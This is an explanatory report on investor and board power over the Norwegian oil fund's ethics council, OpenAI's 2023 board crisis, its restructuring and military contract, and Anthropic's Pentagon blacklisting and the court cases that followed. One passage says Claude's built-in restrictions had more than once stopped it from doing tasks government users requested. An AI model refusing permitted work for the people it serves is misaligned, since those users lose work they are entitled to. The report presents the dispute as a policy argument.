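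In August 2025 the fund sold its stake in Caterpillar because Israel used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US government publicly objected. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) reported that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the council planned to look next at technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. In July, a UN special rapporteur, Francesca Albanese, had written that these three companies gave Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology. On November 4, parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the council's recommendations and stop Norges Bank from acting on the guidelines until there were new ones. According to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*, the stated aim was for the fund to remain a "broad, global index fund."

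Stoltenberg told Bloomberg he feared that the Caterpillar decision would become a "template" and that the fund might have to sell technology holdings worth up to $230 billion (*Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause*, 2025). Those holdings made up about 11% of the fund and were some of its most profitable stocks. The fund pays for much of Norway's public spending, and more than half of its investments are in the United States. Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, warned that some of its practices might build trust at home while weakening its position abroad, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

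Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the council in protest. She said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the technology holdings had never been in danger and that the decision "had no root in reality." The old procedure partly supports her, because the council could only make recommendations and Norges Bank could decline to sell. Stoltenberg's worry was still reasonable, because the bank had just followed the council's advice on Caterpillar and would have struggled to explain publicly why it treated Microsoft differently. But parliament could have addressed this by telling the bank to consider the financial cost of very large exclusions. Instead, it halted new exclusions for every kind of misconduct, most of which had nothing to do with technology companies.

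A sale of that size might have moved share prices for a while and would have carried far more stigma than Storebrand's. But the possibility of one led Norway to change its rules before the council had recommended excluding any of the three companies.

### The 2026 review

A government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, delivered its report on October 15, 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes the main proposals. The council would still investigate companies and assess the risk of serious ethical breaches, but it would no longer recommend a response. Norges Bank would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund would continue to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

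Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial considerations could outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because the committee thought extensive exclusions could reduce long-term returns. Under these rules, even if the council found serious problems with Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, the fund could keep its shares while it talked to the company. Talks might be productive at Microsoft, which has changed its procedures under pressure. They are less promising at Palantir, where the founders can defeat any proposal the fund supports and Storebrand could not get an answer to its questions.

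The committee would also let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund cannot invest in the companies that supply it. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party said it made no sense to refuse to invest in companies that sell Norway defence equipment. These arguments resemble Karp's, but they concern weapons that Norway's allies hold as a deterrent, while Palantir's critics object to software already in use.

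A Green member of parliament called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy," according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026), and the Socialist Left Party said pausing the council had been a mistake. The minority Labour government needs both parties to pass its budget. It will consult on the report before putting its own proposal to parliament.

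## OpenAI: a nonprofit board, its investors and the Pentagon

Palantir's founders can defeat almost any shareholder vote, but OpenAI's investors do not choose its directors. A nonprofit controls the company, and the nonprofit's directors pick their own successors. In November 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they agreed to take him back, although nobody had the legal power to overrule them.

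### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a notice advising every investor to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation." By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no board seat.

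On the morning of November 17, 2023, the board had six members, including Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. The other four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At noon these four told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. In their announcement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments before the announcement.

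The directors could lawfully ignore investors' losses because they appear to have owed a duty only to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, protested that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission."

The investors and employees who opposed the board had no votes, but OpenAI could not function without them. Thrive Capital, a venture fund, was about to lead a purchase of employees' stakes that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal had not closed, so Thrive could still withdraw, and employees would have lost the chance to sell. Thrive and other investors campaigned for Altman's return, and the threat to the sale gave employees a financial reason to join them, in addition to any loyalty they felt.

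Microsoft supplied the cloud computing that OpenAI used to train and run its models. It publicly stood by the partnership but privately pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The board refused on November 19, telling employees that the dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission," and appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

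Microsoft's announcement made it much easier for other employees to leave. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

The directors controlled OpenAI's legal rights, including its contracts and models, but they could not make anyone work there. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it, and the same people would have built similar systems under a board with no duty to the nonprofit's mission. Once the staff had that option, the board's strongest threat, letting OpenAI collapse, was no longer useful. Carrying it out might have delayed OpenAI's research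 for a while, but it would have ended the nonprofit's influence over that research.

The board gave way on November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo left. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook and Twitter officer, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the outside review found

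Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

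The review also criticized the board for moving quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had not expected to destabilize the company. If they had consulted Microsoft and explained their decision to senior staff beforehand, they might have kept some support, or learned in time that they had none.

Fried and Reiter rely largely on press reports and conclude that safety was at least part of the reason the board fired Altman. Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The board also reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. WilmerHale had much better access to the evidence, but OpenAI published only a summary of its review, and the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman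 back.

The two accounts are more closely related than they seem, because a board that must judge whether AI is safe depends on the chief executive for much of its information. If the board stops trusting him, it cannot judge safety well, even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap on investors' profits and end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would keep a significant stake. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on a conversion that removed the cap. OpenAI also needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

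After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect that October. Investors were able to get the profit cap removed because OpenAI needed their money, but they did not gain control because state officials had authority over the charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose the revised plan.

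The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received around one-quarter of the new OpenAI Group PBC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its ordinary stake. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and the right to remove them. The PBC also needs the foundation's approval to change the mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry votes for directors.

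On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, without the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among the conditions that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require changes or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. A contract with the PBC in effect gives the committee the right to approve safety-related actions. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The listed powers of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee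 include no comparable power to hold back a model.

This arrangement depends on directors who mostly supervise themselves. The states required only two foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the PBC's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their different duties to each, given by outside lawyers and the PBC's own chief compliance officer.

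Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert its control in November 2023 but failed, which partly supports his point.

The committee's power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Delaying one model for a few weeks would give staff and investors much less reason to revolt. A long halt to OpenAI's main product could bring back all the threats of 2023, and investors and employees would have more to lose now that the profit cap is gone.

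### Who can enforce the conditions

Only OpenAI and the state's attorney general are parties to the California agreement. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI does not meet the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

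| Condition | Who carries it out | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the PBC's directors | The foundation's board | Both attorneys general |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The PBC's board | Both attorneys general; the foundation, by replacing directors |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The committee | Both attorneys general; the foundation, under its contract with the PBC |
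| Two foundation directors stay off the PBC's board | The foundation | Both attorneys general |
| The foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | The foundation | California's attorney general |
| The PBC reports publicly each year on progress toward its mission | The PBC | California's attorney general |

Employees and users have no rights under the California agreement. Shareholders could probably sue to enforce the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, because it appears in the PBC's charter. But they would be asking a court to make directors disregard the shareholders' own financial interests, and few investors would pay for such a lawsuit.

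California's attorney general can question senior managers every quarter and members of the foundation's mission committee twice a year. The office can also hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions. But the office still depends heavily on what OpenAI tells it. The agreement does not require OpenAI to report individual release decisions, and none of the conditions in the table requires the safety committee to use its powers.

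The agreement also reflects California's economic interest in OpenAI. It praises the jobs and tax revenue that the company brings to the state, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters there. This interest may make the state hesitant to slow the company down. The foundation's directors could even give up the Class N shares, and with them control of the company. They would have to give the attorney general three weeks' notice, but the agreement does not include an automatic veto.

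### From a ban on military use to classified work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI tools. The company's government work remained unclassified until 2026, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*.

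On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, lists three "red lines." The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically.

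The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than that list. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not weaken the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control has no date.

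On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their agreement that bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Covering purchased data closed an obvious gap, since governments can learn a great deal about people from it. The wording does not clearly cover information about Americans that the military collects while monitoring someone else, and it does not protect foreigners. The published terms could allow mass surveillance of foreigners' phone calls, like the Israeli surveillance that led Microsoft to cut off services, if it was lawful and had a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

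OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety systems the company operates, and OpenAI employees with security clearances help oversee their use. The company says this lets it verify that the military respects the limits. If so, it can see much more of its customer's activity than Microsoft can. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. But a model in the cloud can still suggest targets for a person to approve, and outsiders cannot check how well the controls work on classified systems.

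Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March. She said that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons deserved more deliberation. In June, Sarah Yager became the company's first human rights and responsible deployment lead. Forlini (2026) reported in *What the military could do with AI 'keeps me up at night'* that OpenAI had approached her shortly after signing the agreement. Yager has brought in international experts to test how the models answer questions about the laws of war, and engineers have adjusted the models in response. She suspected at first that the company wanted her mainly for its image, and says she still worries about how armies will use AI to choose targets.

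OpenAI's account of the agreement does not mention the board or the Safety and Security Committee, so it leaves open whether either reviewed the deal. The committee had good reason to examine it. OpenAI wrote that it had previously stayed out of classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready." Deciding that they had become ready was a judgment about safe deployment, which is the committee's responsibility. The conditions OpenAI agreed with the states do not clearly assign the committee the wider question of whether the military should have the technology at all. They also do not require OpenAI to notify California before signing a military contract.

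### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, describe OpenAI's directors as "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors and answer only to themselves. By their count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission.

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's social mission and brand to an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

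In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the 1967 borders, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities in response. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) put the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The boycott probably does not explain all of that, since Unilever also warned investors about rising costs the week of the announcement. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors had hurt the company's owner and got the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

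Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, but Altman stayed, while most of the directors and several researchers known for their concern about safety left. Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained now than they were in 2023. He and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which lets a supermajority of investors remove the guardians. Fried expects guardians who know this to push for the mission but back off before investors lose patience.

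The obvious objection is that this "kill switch" defeats the purpose of having guardians. Investors would be most likely to use it when a precaution would cost them a great deal of money, which is when a safety board matters most. They might never need to vote, because the guardians could give in first. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch weakens the guardians' ability to protect the public, but argue that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little anyway, because competitors would take up whatever profitable work those companies refused. That is a good reason for industry-wide rules, but it does not show that investors should be able to remove existing guardians.

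Another possible explanation for both failures is that the guardians had too little practical power to carry out their decisions. Unilever defeated its guardians without a kill switch because it controlled the business, and Altman's supporters defeated theirs because OpenAI could not operate without its staff. Giving investors another way to stop the guardians would not have solved that problem. A formal kill switch could still make conflicts less destructive, since guardians would know in advance whose support they needed.

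OpenAI is also a doubtful example if WilmerHale was right that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. Fried and Reiter answer that the result was the same whatever the motive. The harm to investors was the same, but a board that dismisses a chief executive it distrusts may be doing what ordinary boards do. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a confidential arbitration linked to a dispute the paper discusses.

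### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued over its change from a charity to a profit-making business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also sought to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) argued before the trial that Musk had no standing to bring the charity claim and that no charitable trust existed for him to enforce. If courts accepted that argument, donors in his position would have to rely on the attorneys general to protect the mission.

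On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder.

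OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In June, The Decoder cited a New York Times report that the listing would likely be delayed, apparently mainly because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing instead the work still needed on safety and on cooperation between industry and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

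Both reasons for the IPO delay may be true. OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of at least $1.4 trillion by September, so the earlier target cannot fully explain the delay. But investors then showed less interest than the company had hoped. OpenAI now wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

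Under the current terms, investors who buy OpenAI shares in a listing will not be able to choose its directors. Fried told Gioino that if this made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms. New investors could then weaken the foundation's control without voting, but only if the attorneys general agreed.

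## Anthropic and the Pentagon: investors in a dispute over limits on use

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to give the Pentagon the "all lawful purposes" terms that OpenAI accepted. The government then blacklisted the company in response. Anthropic's investors had put in tens of billions of dollars and expected it to list its shares soon, but they had no vote on the refusal. Some worked to calm the dispute, and a few criticized the company publicly. Nothing public shows that any of them tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on use.

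### From a contract to a blacklist

Anthropic says it has supported the US armed forces since June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to run its models on the government's classified networks. It reached those networks through Amazon's cloud, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*. Its Pentagon contract was reportedly worth about $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to a later appeals court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

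Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were already poor before its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, traced the clashes to May 2025, when the two sides disagreed over state AI laws and the use of AI in law enforcement. The dispute with the Pentagon began by early December, after a tense meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael.

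On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

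The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own policies prohibit it. The dispute came to a head within weeks:

- **February 24:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept the new term.
- **February 26:** Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.
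- **February 27:** President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work.
- **March 3:** Hegseth made a formal determination that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic received the notice the next day.
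- **March 6:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A supply-chain risk designation bars or restricts a supplier's products in defence contracting. Anthropic said the US had historically reserved it for adversaries and had never before publicly applied it to an American company. Before the deadline, Pentagon officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The two threats are hard to reconcile, because compelling supply implies that the military needs Claude, while the designation implies that Claude is too risky to use. Michael said the Pentagon had offered concessions and was willing to keep talking.

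### The argument over lawful use

The Pentagon's case is that the President and the defence secretary, rather than a software supplier, should control military operations because they are the ones who answer for them. If Anthropic could decide which lawful missions Claude supported, the argument goes, a private company could veto part of the armed forces' work. Two of the three appeals court judges who heard the case accepted this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wrote that the President and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks".

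The argument is stronger for AI than for most military equipment. A missile's manufacturer usually can't change how the missile behaves after delivery, but Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and builds restrictions into it. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and can't pause a mission while lawyers discuss a clause.

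Anthropic defended its limits by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, agreed on the first point, writing that no large language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Anthropic also said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" for turning Claude off. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticized the company for doing too little, calling its limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct".

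Defence officials told Semafor that the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. This was one of their weaker arguments, because if the law fully covered both uses, the limits would hardly have restricted the military further. OpenAI's experience also suggests that the law did not fully cover them, since OpenAI had to add wording about commercially purchased data within days of signing. The Pentagon could still object that even a redundant clause gives the supplier a say in interpreting it.

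These arguments give the Pentagon a good reason to end the contract and buy from someone else. They don't by themselves justify discouraging other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which was its investors' main worry.

### What investors stood to lose

Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, according to Mathews (2026) in the Fortune article *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. She cited Bloomberg's estimate that the Pentagon contract was worth roughly 1% of annual revenue. A person who spoke to Reuters put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of about $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. On those figures, a few days' growth could have replaced the revenue from the contract.

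Sales to businesses made up about 80% of revenue, or roughly $15 billion a year at that rate. Hegseth said the designation would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Many large American companies sell something to the Pentagon, and if his order had removed a tenth of those sales to businesses, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract.

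Anthropic said Hegseth had no authority to go that far. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered Claude only when they used it directly in Pentagon contracts. On that reading, an aircraft manufacturer could keep using Claude for its airline business but not for its work on a fighter jet.

Customers could also leave even if the law didn't require them to. Some investors feared that companies would avoid Anthropic to prevent conflict with the administration, one person told Reuters. The concern was reasonable, because after the appeals court ruling in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

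### How the investors responded

Most reports about the largest investors rely on people who would not give their names. The investors who spoke openly were mostly smaller.

| Investor | Reported conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chief executive Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Hegseth | Albergotti, citing two unnamed people briefed on the meeting |
| Amazon | Jassy discussed the dispute with Amodei | Reuters, citing two unnamed people |
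| Lightspeed and Iconiq (venture capital firms) | Contacted Anthropic's executives | Reuters, citing two unnamed people |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq | Discussed possible solutions with other investors | Reuters, citing one unnamed person |
| Other investors | Asked contacts in the Trump administration to ease tensions | Reuters, citing two unnamed people |
| Alpha Funds (J.D. Russell) | Respected the limits but regretted the public dispute | On the record, to Mathews |
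| Amerocap (Jacques Tohme) | Disagreed with Anthropic's position | On the record, to Mathews |
| 3 Comma Capital (Patrick Hable) | Supported the refusal | On the record, to Mathews |
| 3LB Seed Capital (Alberto Emprin) | Supported Amodei in a published article | Public |

Amazon had the most to lose on both sides. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, the largest user of its Trainium AI chips, but it also sells cloud services to the government. Hegseth's broadest order barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, so it could have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and one of its most important customers. Jassy therefore had strong reasons both to want the order withdrawn and to avoid arguing with Hegseth. Some Amazon employees joined workers at Google and Microsoft in urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

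Albergotti's account of the meeting comes from people who heard about it, and Amazon declined to comment. On March 4, the day the article appeared, the Information Technology Industry Council sent a letter expressing concern about designating a company as a supply-chain risk over "a procurement dispute", without naming Anthropic. The trade group's members include OpenAI and two Anthropic investors, Amazon and Nvidia. The letter let these companies object without any of them confronting Hegseth alone, although nothing published shows that Amazon or Nvidia asked for it.

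Other investors also avoided public comment, though not necessarily because they opposed Anthropic. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. The headline of Albergotti's article, that investors "don't have its back", is stronger than this evidence supports.

The people who spoke to Reuters said investors had told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement. Several complained about Amodei's manner, saying that he had antagonized Pentagon officials when he should have cultivated them. One person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some of the same investors thought he could no longer back down without alienating employees and the many consumers who had started using Claude because of his stance.

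*Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on March 5 Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked internal memo and said he still hoped for a resolution. He did not give up either limit. Investors who wanted better diplomacy may have influenced the apology, but he also had his own reason to make it, since he was still trying to negotiate.

Mathews spoke to only six people, so her article shows that investors disagreed, but not which view was more common. Some had invested through pooled vehicles, and one had recently sold. Russell said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints", but he expected little financial damage. Hable expected the dispute to help Anthropic and said that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Mathews noted that many early investors had ties to effective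 altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good possible, and that others were in Europe, where sympathy for the Pentagon is weaker. Anthropic had talked about safety since its founding, so investors who strongly disliked that approach had less reason to invest.

### Investors' formal powers, and the board's role

Investors had little formal power to reverse the decision. A forum post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes who controlled Anthropic's seven board seats shortly before the November listing. Holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one director. Common shareholders elected two, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, controlled the other four seats, one of which was vacant.

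Some investors may have had further rights by contract. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter required either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. Whether those matters included government contracts is not public. No report describes an investor using a veto, starting a lawsuit or trying to remove a director over the dispute.

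Investors can also withhold money, but Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so that threat would have had little effect. The company was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors, and a similar sale had given OpenAI's staff a reason to oppose its board in 2023. But Anthropic's investors thought many employees supported the refusal, so threatening the sale might have turned the staff against the investors.

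Little is known about what Anthropic's directors did. Amodei, who is a director as well as chief executive, announced the refusal. The Reuters, Semafor and Fortune accounts describe his decisions and his talks with investors, but none mentions a board vote or the trustees. A board would normally discuss a threat of this size, though Anthropic's did not have to vote. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could lawfully accept lost sales.

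The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board could in principle protect it from investors who wanted the company to give in. The dispute did not test that protection, because investors sought a compromise and did not try to overrule the company. There is also no sign that the trustees had to encourage Amodei to hold firm.

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. One case went to Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco who had approved Alphabet's settlement the year before. On August 27 she ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier but that its broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

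Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which would make little sense if officials feared sabotage. She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Her ruling removed the measure investors had feared most.

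The administration was not united on the blacklist. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. Hegseth had made it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulation did not require bad motives, so Anthropic's restrictions could qualify. He accepted that Anthropic had no kill switch, but noted that the company shaped Claude's behavior in each new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

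The majority also allowed the Pentagon to make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. It rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no advance notice, because the company had since seen the Pentagon's supporting material and responded to it without success.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading fits the facts better, since Anthropic had written its limits into the contract and openly refused to remove them. But the majority's worry about unreliable software applies even if the supplier is honest.

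Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The law in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that definition. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin's decision did not bind it. Anthropic therefore remains barred from the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them, but under Lin's ruling it can still do business with other agencies and with contractors on unrelated work.

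The courts' views of the Pentagon's motives are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish a critic. The appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term they considered essential. The findings concern separate designations, but both designations came from decisions the same officials made over the same few days.

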